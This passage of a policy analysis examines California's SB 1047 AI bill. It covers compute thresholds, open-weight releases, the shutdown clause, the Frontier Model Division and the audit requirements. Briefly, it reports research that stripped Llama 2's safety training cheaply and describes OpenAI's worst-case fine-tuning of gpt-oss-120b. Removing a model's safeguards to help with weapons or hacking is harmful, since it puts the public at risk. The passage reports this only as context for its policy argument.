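The lawyers claimed that at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. They said the number of models the bill covered would probably triple within a year.

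All three figures were for original training, but the test applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. Nobody was known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations when the firm wrote, so there were probably no covered models to fine-tune. GPT-4 was a doubtful example even on the firm's own terms, since Epoch's usual estimate for its training is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

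The firm's list weakens one of the supporters' claims. The Assembly committee's staff had said in June that the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, and Wiener's reply to the investors similarly assumed that frontier models were some way below 10^26. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google had announced in December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. One more generation of models would close that gap.

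Y Combinator was worried about more ordinary software. Its founders' letter suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to social media recommendation systems. Wiener replied that the term "frontier model", which the founders had used, did not appear in the bill. The bill's title did include "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models", but he was right on the substance. Although the definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include a recommendation system, the compute and cost thresholds would have excluded any system that took less than 10^26 operations to train.

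### Could anyone have calculated the cost?

Midha also asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, data purchases, earlier training runs, and payments to people who rate a model's answers. The June version of the bill had already excluded salaries, data purchases and human raters by counting only the cost of the "quantity of computing power" used in training.

His question about earlier runs was harder. If a developer abandons a run and starts again, it is unclear from the text whether the computing used in the first attempt counts as training the final model. The enrolled text was also unclear about training in stages. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and then improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations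 on the first stage and 6 × 10^25 on the second. A court would probably have added the two, which puts the total over the threshold. But the company could have argued that the second stage was fine-tuning, which counted under the bill only if the model being fine-tuned was already covered, and that its pre-trained model was not. The second stage was usually small in 2024, but by July 2025 xAI was presenting Grok 4 as having used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

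A coalition objected to the bill's use of an "average market price" for computing in an August letter to Newsom, published by the R Street Institute. Cloud companies negotiate separately with large customers and offer discounts for long contracts, so the coalition thought that finding this price would be "difficult to impossible" and would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". It was right that the market has no single price. In mid-2024, an hour on an H100 cost from about $2 to more than $4, depending on the provider and contract length.

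The uncertainty would have mattered less than the coalition suggested. The bill used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the company would have made the estimate and the state would have had to show that it was unreasonable. The estimate would also have affected coverage only near the cost threshold. If one expert put the average price at $1 and another at $2, they would disagree only about whether the bill covered runs between 10^26 and 1.44 × 10^26 operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would cost about $347 million at the lower price and $694 million at the higher one, so the bill would have covered it either way.

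The vague pricing standard could have helped a company close to the cost threshold. A developer with a training run of 10^26 operations could have cited long-term contracts at $1.40 per GPU-hour and concluded that the bill did not cover its model. The Attorney General would then have had to learn about the run and argue over cloud prices before raising any safety question.

### Would a later rival have escaped?

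In their joint letter in June, the think tanks objected that under the cost floor, a company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a similar model six months later, at lower prices, without facing the same rules.

The critics were right that the cost of training a covered model could later fall below the $100 million floor. Epoch has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $110 million would drop below the floor in about four months. One that cost $139 million would take about 15 months, and a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take more than seven years. The problem therefore mainly affected models just over the line. "In perpetuity" also overstated the burden, because developers had to make annual filings only while the model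 remained in commercial or public use.

This unequal treatment is unfair to the earlier company and worse for safety. If the first model turned out to be dangerous, the cheaper copy would be just as dangerous, and nobody would have had to test it. A supporter could answer that the first company's tests would have shown what a model of that size could do. That would help if the results were reassuring, but if they were alarming, the law would still not have covered the second company's model until the legislature lowered the cost floor.

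The think tanks' objection is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen Horowitz's, because the think tanks expected falling costs to remove companies from the bill's coverage, while the firm expected them to bring more companies in. The think tanks were right about the version of the bill that both were discussing.

### Was compute a fair measure of danger?

Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had also used, mainly as a way to leave companies alone. Developers had tested the models already released, all of which fell below the threshold, and he believed the evidence showed that those models could not cause critical harm. On this reasoning, the threshold reflected the size of the models tested so far rather than anything special about 10^26 operations, and it would have needed to rise as companies tested larger models.

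They reached that size quickly. Epoch estimated that xAI used between 4 and 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3, released in February 2025, and that OpenAI used more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5, released the same month. These estimates are rough because companies rarely publish such figures. If compute grew from GPT-4's level at the 4.1-fold annual rate that the investors cited, the largest runs would have reached about 1.4 × 10^27 operations by March 2026. That is an extrapolation, but even a run a fifth of that size would pass both of the bill's thresholds at the 2024 prices used above.

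The trend has not been smooth. Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5, though more capable, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A model's performance now also depends on how long it works on a problem when somebody uses it, but the bill counted only training compute.

Smaller models pose the more serious problem for the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. On the assumptions above, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as the bill's definition probably would have. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 roughly matched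 OpenAI's best publicly available model on math and programming tests.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had taken about 2.1 million chip-hours to train, or some $4 million of computing on the same assumptions. Before releasing it, the company's researchers fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it did not reach the level at which OpenAI's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The result supports Wiener's view that models far below the bill's thresholds were not yet capable of catastrophe. But OpenAI's decision to run the test suggests it did not think a model's size was enough to show whether it was dangerous.

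Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest that two years after 2024, a company could match a 10^26 model of that year with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, costing some $17 million at $2 an hour. Their uncertainty range, from a halving of the required compute every five months to one every 14, puts the cost between about $5 million and $42 million, still below the bill's $100 million floor. On these figures, by 2026 the bill would have exempted newly trained models with the same abilities that worried legislators in 2024. The performance clause that legislators deleted in June would have covered those models, but it would also have covered the small companies that Wiener had promised to leave alone.

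Some models might be dangerous even when trained with far less compute. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a specialised model like this might help someone develop a pathogen even if it had no general language ability. SB 1047 listed biological weapons among its critical harms but set no lower threshold for biological models.

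Compute still had a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate it before training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) accepted that compute was a crude proxy for risk. They recommended using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then choosing safeguards based on tests of the models themselves. The enrolled text was fairly close to this approach. Passing the thresholds triggered the paperwork, audits and testing, while the limits on releasing a model depended on the risk it posed. But because the legislature had removed the exemption for models that looked harmless, a developer whose tests found no danger would still have had to file statements and pay auditors for as long as it offered the model.

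## Would the bill have ended open-weight releases?

The bill's duties were hardest to meet for companies that publish their weights. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. No company can do this to copies that other people have downloaded. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept copying the files.

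Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider what people could do with it once its refusals are removed.

Critics disagreed about how badly SB 1047 would affect open-weight releases. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Others argued only that publication would stay legal but become too risky for companies near the frontier. The AI Alliance, for instance, predicted that liability for other people's uses would make releasing open models "unviable".

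### Ball's claim and the early texts

Even in its February version, the bill would not have ended all open-weight releases, because it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with similar abilities. No openly available model had reached that size when the AI Alliance published its statement that spring. But Ball had noticed that the clause on similar abilities was a particular threat to open developers, who specialise in efficiency. New open models were already matching GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters. If a smaller open model had matched a 10^26 model in the same way, the bill would have covered it too.

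A developer could release a covered model openly, free of the shutdown duty, if the model had a safety determination. Otherwise, the developer had to be able to shut down copies held by any "person". The California Legislature's 8 April print defined that word to include individuals and companies of every kind, so as written, the duty extended to copies on strangers' laptops. No developer could shut down every copy and derivative of a model as widely distributed as Meta's Llama 3. The AI Alliance said that people had downloaded it more than a million times and uploaded over 600 models derived from it.

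The bill's rules on release were less absolute than Ball made them look. He quoted a list of things a developer had to do, such as "prevent an individual" from using a derivative to cause a critical harm, but he left out the instruction that introduced the list in the April version, which was to implement "reasonable safeguards and requirements". Under that version, developers also had to set reasonable requirements for people who made derivatives. This would have been awkward for open-source projects, since the standard definition of open-source software forbids licences that restrict what users may do with it.

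The AI Alliance thought that few if any models would obtain the exemption, because the test took into account expert fine-tuning, which "could introduce almost anything". The Alliance overlooked that a skill did not count if an attacker could just as easily teach it to a smaller model. Ball was essentially right about how early versions of the bill treated covered models without an exemption.

### The "kill switch"

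Legislators rewrote the shutdown clause at least three times.

| Print | What the developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 7 February and 8 April | The model, with all copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
| 5 June | Copies and derivatives held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except models obtained under standard licences |
| 3 July | Covered models, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
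| 22 August and enrolled text | Covered models and derivatives, both only if "controlled by a developer" |

In the California Legislature's June print, a copy running on a large cloud company's machines still counted, even if the developer had nothing to do with it. The exception for standard licences solved most of that problem. According to MultiState, the exception was a response to open-source advocates, who had argued that only closed models could comply. But it covered any licence that the developer did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately. Read literally, that might have included the click-through terms of a closed chatbot, which would have defeated the clause's purpose. Limiting the duty to models the developer controlled was a better solution, and the drafters adopted it for derivatives about two weeks later.

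Andreessen Horowitz objected on 2 August that the new limit applied only to derivatives, while the duty to shut down covered models applied "whether in the control of the developer or not". The firm read the wording correctly. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative, but it was also a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A court would probably have treated an identical copy as a derivative. Otherwise the limit would have protected developers from responsibility for modified copies but not for identical ones, which makes no sense. Still, a company about to spend $100 million on a model could reasonably want more certainty.

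The firm got the change within three weeks. The California Legislature's comparison of the last two versions of the bill shows that by 22 August the words "controlled by a developer" applied to covered models as well, which conceded the firm's drafting point. The limit had evidently not been "crystal clear" on 1 July, when Wiener claimed in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a recent amendment had already made it so.

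Wiener wrote that limiting the duty to the developer's own models "was always my intent", and every change from June onwards supports him. The amendment therefore did not show that he had ever wanted to regulate other people's copies. He was less convincing when he said he believed the bill had "never" required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, because the February and April texts did require that, whatever he intended.

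Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet dataset, made a different objection to the kill switch in Fortune on 6 August. She argued that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Her worry applies more to closed models than to open ones. A start-up that rents access to a company's model can lose it overnight, with or without a law, but one that has downloaded the weights can keep using its copy. After June, the bill did not require developers to be able to delete such copies.

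Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors, which criminals can use as easily as governments. That would have been a serious problem if the bill had required developers to build a remote switch into published weights. For a model on its own servers, a company could have complied by being able to stop the jobs and cut off access, and the August *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* noted that the bill required no particular method. Andreessen Horowitz added that every developer would need a switch because nobody can tell before training whether a model will be covered. But companies budget their computing in advance, so only those close to the thresholds would have been in doubt.

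Some supporters thought the final clause was too generous. thezvi called it a "special exemption" for open models, because only closed developers had to be able to stop all copies of their models. He also warned that nobody would be able to shut down an open model if that became necessary.

### What the enrolled text still required

In the spring, the AI Alliance had asked that the bill limit a developer's duties to situations the developer controlled. The California Legislature granted about half of this request in the enrolled text.

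| Duty | Limited to derivatives the developer controlled? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | Yes |
| Full shutdown | Yes |
| Reporting safety incidents | Yes |
| Testing the risks of derivatives | No |
| Reasonable care to stop derivatives enabling critical harm | No |
| Reasonable care to make derivatives' actions traceable | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | No |

Suppose a company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wanted to publish its weights. To test what the model could do after others modified it, the company would probably have asked specialists to remove the model's refusals, train it further on biology or hacking, and measure how much it helped people compared with what they could find elsewhere. If the help was negligible, the company could have published the weights and kept its test records in case the Attorney General asked for them.

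If tests had found that a model could substantially help with a biological weapon, the company could still have sold access to it on its own servers, with filters, monitoring and identity checks. Under the bill, developers were to take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when testing. Safeguards that a stranger could remove for a few hundred dollars would have counted for little. The enrolled text therefore set the same standard for open and closed models, but a dangerous model would have been more likely to fail it if open.

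OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and then published the model, so the testing was feasible, at least for a well-funded company. But that example does not show what a developer would have done if the result had been bad or its own experts had disagreed about it. Andreessen Horowitz's clients would have been more worried about those cases, because publication cannot be undone and a court would be judging the decision after a disaster.

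The enrolled text was also unclear about how to compare a new model with its rivals. Suppose one company had already published a dangerous covered model, and a second wanted to publish an equally capable one, which might add almost nothing to the danger. The second company could not have relied on the exclusion for publicly accessible information, because it covered only information available from sources "other than a covered model". It would have had to use the other exclusion, for harm that its own release did not cause or materially enable. The *Section-By-Section Summary* suggested that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, which would have favoured the second company.

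Open developers might also have had trouble ending their compliance filings. The bill required an annual statement of compliance for as long as a covered model remained in commercial or public use, or available for it. A closed developer could stop filing by retiring the model, but if an open developer removed its download page, other people would keep using and sharing the weights. On a literal reading, the open developer might have owed California an annual statement about a model it had abandoned years before. The cost would have been small beside a $100 million training run, but only publishing the weights created this burden, and the critics seem to have missed it.

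### The objections from open-source developers

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote their 8 August letter about the July text, which was harder on open developers than the enrolled bill. They objected to requiring developers to name specific tests and results sufficient for "reasonable assurance", especially for derivatives. They had a point, since a developer cannot test modifications that nobody has thought of yet.

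The August amendments partly addressed the critics' objections. The enrolled text required a testing procedure in which the developer took reasonable care to evaluate the risks, so developers no longer had to specify in advance which results would prove a model safe enough, but the procedure still had to cover derivatives of the model.

They also repeated the word processor comparison in their letter, but their point about privacy was stronger. Developers can control what users do with a general-purpose tool only by monitoring them, and many people run open models on their own machines to avoid being monitored. SB 1047 did not require developers to monitor users, but it would have indirectly rewarded it, because a company that monitored its customers could have released a more capable model than one that had no way to do so.

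The three organisations also complained that the bill's definition of open source was too narrow, because it covered only models that people could freely modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The enrolled text no longer defined the term, and its thresholds and duties applied to all covered models regardless of licence.

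Howard thought that regulating finished products instead of models would protect the public without preventing open development. This would work well for hospitals, banks and employers, because regulators can find them and inspect the systems they use. But someone who downloads weights to plan an attack will not register his deployment with anyone, so publication is the last point at which AI regulation could stop him. Howard's proposal is therefore persuasive for ordinary harms but weak for the ones SB 1047 covered, unless controls on materials and targets are good enough to stop the attacker later.

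Howard and the AI Alliance also argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can study a model and find its flaws. Open-source software has a good record on this. But a web server's owner installs a fix because he wants to be protected, while someone misusing a model wants the flaw and can keep the old version. Openness helps defenders understand how models fail, but it cannot take a dangerous ability away from people who already have the weights.

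Wiener answered that he strongly supported open-source AI and that the claim of an effective ban was "false". He pointed to the shutdown amendment, a new advisory council and the board seat reserved for the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz replied that these changes relieved open developers of no duties, and that the council's guidelines could only add to their burden. The shutdown amendment did relieve them of one duty, but the firm was otherwise right. By July, Wiener could fairly deny that the bill was a ban. He went too far in writing that it "does nothing to stifle" open-source development, because a company with a borderline model would have had a legal reason to keep it closed.

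The AI Alliance worried about small companies, which often build on open models that larger companies have paid for. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that these companies would have duties of their own, because "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. It based this on the definition of a derivative, which set no minimum amount of modification. But that definition mainly determined which copies the original developer had to account for, and the duties themselves fell on developers of covered models. Under the enrolled text, a start-up that adapted a covered model for tax advice would have had no duties unless its own fine-tuning passed both thresholds. Its main risk was that larger companies would publish fewer models for it to adapt.

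### Did the definition leave out cheap fine-tunes?

Taken literally, the enrolled bill's definition of a derivative left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would have made the bill much less relevant to open models. If someone had downloaded a covered model and spent $50,000 fine-tuning it to help with weapons, the result would not have been a derivative. The clause on fine-tuned copies applied only to projects costing between $10 million and about $42 million at 2024 prices.

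The $10 million floor for derivatives was almost certainly a mistake. In the definition of a covered model, the same words spared people doing modest fine-tuning. In the definition of a derivative, they had the opposite effect, because small projects should remain the original developer's responsibility. Somebody seems to have copied the phrase from one definition to the other without reversing it.

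Supporters read the bill as though the gap did not exist. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative simply as "a copy of or modified version of a covered model". thezvi wrote that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. Freeing open developers from responsibility for cheap modifications would have given them most of what they wanted, and if the sponsors had meant to do that, it is hard to believe nobody would have mentioned it. The wording was in print by 22 August, and the Assembly passed it unchanged six days later.

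A court would have had several ways around the problem. The bill instructed judges to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. It also counted copies combined with other software as derivatives, a category that might include almost any fine-tuned model in a working application. The protocol had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, with no minimum cost. And if a developer published a model that criminals could easily modify to give advice on weapons, the state could have argued that the covered model itself materially enabled the harm. But a defendant facing a penalty of tens of millions of dollars would have raised the literal reading, and might have won on some of the claims.

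### Which open developers would have been affected

In 2024, Meta was the open-weight developer most likely to be affected. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 31 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $62 million, so the model would have been below both thresholds. The bill would have covered a successor trained with three times the compute, and Meta was planning larger models.

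In November 2024, Epoch's researchers estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months on several benchmarks and by about 15 months in training compute. If that lag had held, open models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have become common around the middle of 2026. Under the bill, developers would have had time to see how closed models of the same size behaved before deciding whether to publish their own.

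The gap in ability then narrowed faster than the gap in compute. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag of open models on its capabilities index at about three months. The lag may be longer on the skills that matter most for critical harm. A month earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found that the best American model it tested completed over 20 per cent more software-engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Many of the open models that narrowed the gap were relatively cheap to train. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were far below the thresholds, so SB 1047 would not have affected their release.

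The bill would have affected only companies that trained very large models and then released the weights, and few companies did, which weakens the prediction that it would have ended open releases near the frontier. xAI may have been one such company. In August 2025 it published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, and Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3 took well over 10^26 operations, so xAI would have had to consider what people could do with a modified copy before publishing it. By then the model would have been about a year old, and xAI could have argued that newer systems had made it much less useful to an attacker.

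Meta became more cautious about open releases even without the bill. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company had announced Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model, in April, but did not publish its weights that year. If SB 1047 had been law, critics would probably have blamed it for that decision.

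## What powers would the Frontier Model Division have had?

Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, predicted that developers of open models would probably be unable to follow the safety guidelines that California officials would write under the bill. He thought recent federal advice on preventing misuse already included steps that open developers could not take. He also objected to "unelected bureaucrats" writing the guidelines, a job the bill gave to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, until August 2024.

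### The office as introduced

The February version of SB 1047 placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which mainly oversees the state government's own computer projects. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged fees.

By 16 April, the California Legislature's text of SB 1047 listed fourteen tasks for the Frontier Model Division. Many were clerical, such as publishing incident reports without the companies' names. The Division would also have had to run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law. It could not have fined a company or blocked a release, but it would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

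The Division would also have had to describe which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. In a proclaimed emergency, a California governor can suspend some state laws and commandeer private property. The bill would not have changed those powers, but it would have required officials to plan for using them against AI companies. Libertarians had at least as much reason to worry about this as about the fees, but the think tanks' June letter did not mention it.

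The California Chamber of Commerce objected on 5 April that the Division had "an ambiguous and ambitious purview" (CalChamber, 2024). It also complained that the bill required developers to report "unsafe behavior" by a model without defining "unsafe". Within two weeks, the drafters partly addressed this complaint by limiting such reports to behaviour that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. By July they had dropped the word "unsafe".

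### Covered guidance

Most of the Division's early power came from one short line. A developer without a safety exemption had to "implement all covered guidance" before training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March print lists what the term included:

- guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from the Division;
- industry best practices, including the safety practices of companies with comparable models;
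- standards or practices that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognised;
- safety standards set by standard-setting organisations.

The bill did not explain what a company should do when these sources disagreed. If one developer published its tests for dangerous abilities so that outsiders could check them, and another kept its tests secret so that attackers could not learn from them, a third company could not follow both. The clause on expert opinion also meant that a campaign group's recommendation could become a legal duty if enough academics accepted it, without a vote by any public body.

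The April print removed the last two items on the list and limited the others to guidance relevant to the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. It also changed the guidance the Division had to issue from what was "sufficient" to prevent unreasonable risks to only what was "necessary". But developers still had to implement all the guidance, and their safety protocols had to meet any other criteria the Division stated in it. The Division could therefore have added to the law's requirements without new legislation.

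California's administrative law might have limited the Division. A state agency generally cannot enforce a rule that applies to a whole industry unless it has adopted the rule as a regulation, which involves publishing a draft, taking public comments and passing a legal review by a separate office. Developers could have argued that compulsory guidance was a regulation and had to go through this procedure, a question the bill did not address.

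The 5 June version of the bill still defined "covered guidance", so the think tanks were describing the current text when they complained on 14 June about "implementing safety guidance from multiple sources". The Assembly's privacy committee proposed deleting the term four days later. The 3 July version required developers only to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable bodies. This change limited the Division's control over developers more than any other amendment before August, and critics who later described the guidelines as binding had missed it.

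A duty to "consider" the state's guidance is much lighter than a duty to "implement" it, but ignoring the guidance would still have been risky for a company. If its model had contributed to a disaster, the Attorney General could have shown a judge that the company had read the guidance and rejected it. Courts often accept published safety guidance as evidence of what a careful person would do, though they need not treat it as decisive.

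### Fees and financial records

In the June letter, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, the think tanks counted fees for the Division among the costs that could drive AI companies out of California. A fee on each certification resembles a tax on training large models, but the bill capped the fees at the reasonable costs of administering the programme, and the Division could not spend the money until the legislature appropriated it. The cap also had a legal purpose, because California's constitution treats a regulatory charge above reasonable costs as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

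The bill gave no figure for the fees. If the Division had cost $10 million a year and five developers had filed certifications, an equal split would have been $2 million each, or 2 per cent of the cost of the cheapest training run that the June bill covered. A company spending that much on computing could have paid, although the think tanks wrote of "many AI companies", which suggested a burden on much smaller firms. Each share would have been larger if fewer companies had trained covered models.

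The cap did not limit the size of the office, because a Division that took on more work would have had higher reasonable costs and could have charged more to cover them. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen and Ball warned that regulators, once created, look for things to regulate. The fee would have made this easier because the legislature would not have had to pay for a growing office, although it could still have refused to release the money.

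The think tanks also predicted that the Division would have "an incentive to investigate AI companies' finances and other records" to check that they were not training covered models. After the bill gained a $100 million threshold, enforcing it would have required checking what companies had spent. The bill itself gave the Division no inspection power, but California law lets the head of a state department subpoena records on matters within the department's jurisdiction.

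The letter could have made a stronger case by citing the duties of cloud companies. Cluster operators would have had to keep records on their largest customers, including card or account numbers, and the Division could have asked to see them. State officials could have learned a good deal about an AI company's spending without asking the company.

### Power over the bill's own reach

The April version of the bill would have required the Division only to issue guidance on the thresholds, by July 2026. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to let the Division reset the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027 and accredit the auditors who would check developers' compliance. The committee's staff acknowledged that these changes would let the Division decide both who the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. They therefore put the Division under a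 new five-member Board of Frontier Models and moved it to the Government Operations Agency, which already contained the Department of Technology.

The staff described the Division's discretion over the thresholds as "considerably constrained". New thresholds would have had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and apply to the models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm. These limits would have given a company grounds to challenge a threshold in court, but officials choosing between two plausible figures could have cited scientific literature for either.

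In their August letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face said this gave the Division "broad latitude". They asked for clear statutory requirements to update the definition regularly, in consultation with academics, civil society, businesses and the open-source community. The July print already met much of this request. It required annual updates that took account of input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community, though this non-exhaustive list did not mention civil society.

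The three organisations expected the thresholds to become obsolete as computing improved, and wanted regulators to raise them quickly once larger models proved harmless. Libertarians worried instead that officials would lower them. The bill required the Division to follow the evidence in either direction, but did not specify how much evidence of harmlessness would justify a higher threshold, or how soon the Division had to act on it.

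### The Board of Frontier Models

Wiener dropped the Division in August, as Anthropic had asked. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described its replacement as a nine-member board "rather than a new sub-agency", and said several duties went to the Government Operations Agency. In the enrolled text, the agency wrote the regulations and guidance and the Board only approved them, though thezvi wrote that the Board would issue them.

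The California Legislature's enrolled text set out the Board's membership, starting in 2026:

| Appointed by | Members |
|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One person each from the open-source community and the AI industry; one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
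| Senate Rules Committee | Two members, with no particular background required |

Board members could not have a financial interest in any entity that the Board regulated. This would have kept a shareholder in Google or Meta off the Board, even in the industry seat. That seat would also have been hard to fill with someone who had trained a frontier model, since such people usually own shares in the company they worked for.

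The text required members to be free of outside influence but let whoever appointed them remove them at any time. That makes them more accountable than Ball suggested by calling them "unelected bureaucrats", and less independent than the drafters claimed. The governor would have chosen five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and also appoints the secretary who runs the agency. One politician could therefore have strongly influenced both the writing and approval of the rules.

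Here is how the state's powers changed between April and the final bill.

| Power | 16 April | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received filings and incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Safety guidance | Developers had to implement it | Developers had to consider it | Developers had to consider it |
| Compute thresholds | Guidance only | Binding rules from 2027 | Binding rules from 2027 |
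| Third-party audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2028, with guidance on method | Every year from 2026, with binding rules on method |
| Fees | Up to reasonable costs | Up to reasonable costs | None |
| Advice on emergencies | Yes | Yes | None |

The amendment fully resolved the objection to fees by moving the agency's costs to taxpayers. This was an awkward result for free-market critics, who had cited the state's budget deficit in the same letter. The enrolled text also paid any penalties into a fund that supports the Attorney General's enforcement work. Officials would therefore still have had some financial incentive to bring cases, but the bill allowed large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

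The concern about financial records weakened because cloud companies would have given their customer records to the Attorney General, who already investigated businesses across the state, instead of to an office that dealt only with AI. Someone would still have had to examine a company's computing costs if its model was close to the $100 million threshold.

The power over thresholds remained and became broader, because the new rules had to apply to models that posed "significant risk" rather than "greatest risk", the wording in the July print. More models can pose a significant risk than the greatest risk, so the agency could have defended a low threshold more easily. The main new safeguard was the Board's approval, along with the ordinary procedure for regulations.

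The definition of a covered model also did not limit a new threshold to future training runs. If a company had trained a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $111 million, and the agency had lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25 the following year, the model might have become a covered model after the fact. Its developer could not have gone back to adopt a safety protocol before training. A court would probably have avoided that result, but the drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence.

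Ball wrote his essay after Wiener had agreed to drop the Division, since it mentions Nancy Pelosi's opposition, which she announced on 16 August. His complaint about "nebulous" guidelines still had some basis. The agency had to issue guidance every year that included "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' duties, though developers only had to consider it. The guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the federal AI Safety Institute. If the institute recommended a practice that open developers could not adopt, as Ball believed it had, California's guidance might well have repeated it.

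A reader of thezvi's guide on LessWrong doubted that the amended bill would limit the state to catastrophic risk. The reader imagined Newsom seeing an offensive image made by xAI's Grok and asking the Attorney General to shut the model down. Abolishing the Division would not have prevented this, because the Attorney General had always held the power to sue. But the Attorney General would have needed to prove a breach of the safety duties, and an offensive image is not evidence of one. The realistic danger, which many regulated industries already face, was that officials angry about something else would search a company's paperwork for mistakes.

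### The compulsory audits

The audit requirements became stricter as the Division became weaker. The April print required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", and called for the Division to provide an optional accreditation scheme. The privacy committee then proposed that from 2028 a developer should need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. In the same analysis, committee staff wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was narrowly true, because the state would not have issued the certificates, but a company would have needed permission from a state-approved private auditor, which is quite close to a licence.

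Legislators removed this requirement in the 3 July version of the bill and substituted an annual audit that did not delay a release. They also dropped accreditation. The August amendments brought the audits forward by two years and replaced the Division's advice on auditing with binding rules from the agency. Free-market critics who welcomed the end of the Division therefore got a bill that regulated auditing more heavily.

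An auditor would have had access to unredacted safety documents and assessed whether the developer had met the bill's requirements. The auditor's report would have had to identify any failures, examine the company's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The bill did not require auditors to judge for themselves whether a model was safe, so a developer could have received a clean report for carefully following a weak protocol, unless the auditor concluded that the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

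Private inspection has some appeal for libertarians. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products since the 1890s, and insurance companies paid for much of its early work. Many manufacturers sought its approval because customers and insurers wanted it. SB 1047 would instead have created demand for auditors by law, so audits could have been profitable even if nobody found them useful. People also argued about who would have earned that money.

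Developers would also have chosen and paid their own auditors. The same conflict of interest in financial auditing contributed to the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the firm approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The agency's rules had to protect auditors' independence but were not due until a year after audits began. In 2024 few people outside the leading AI companies had ever tested a frontier model, so the first auditors would probably have been former employees of those companies or researchers who hoped to work with them.

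Unlike the duty to file compliance statements, the requirement that "a developer of a covered model" hire an auditor every year had no end date. The think tanks' phrase "in perpetuity" fit the bill's wording on audits better than its wording on filings.

### How other AI regulators work

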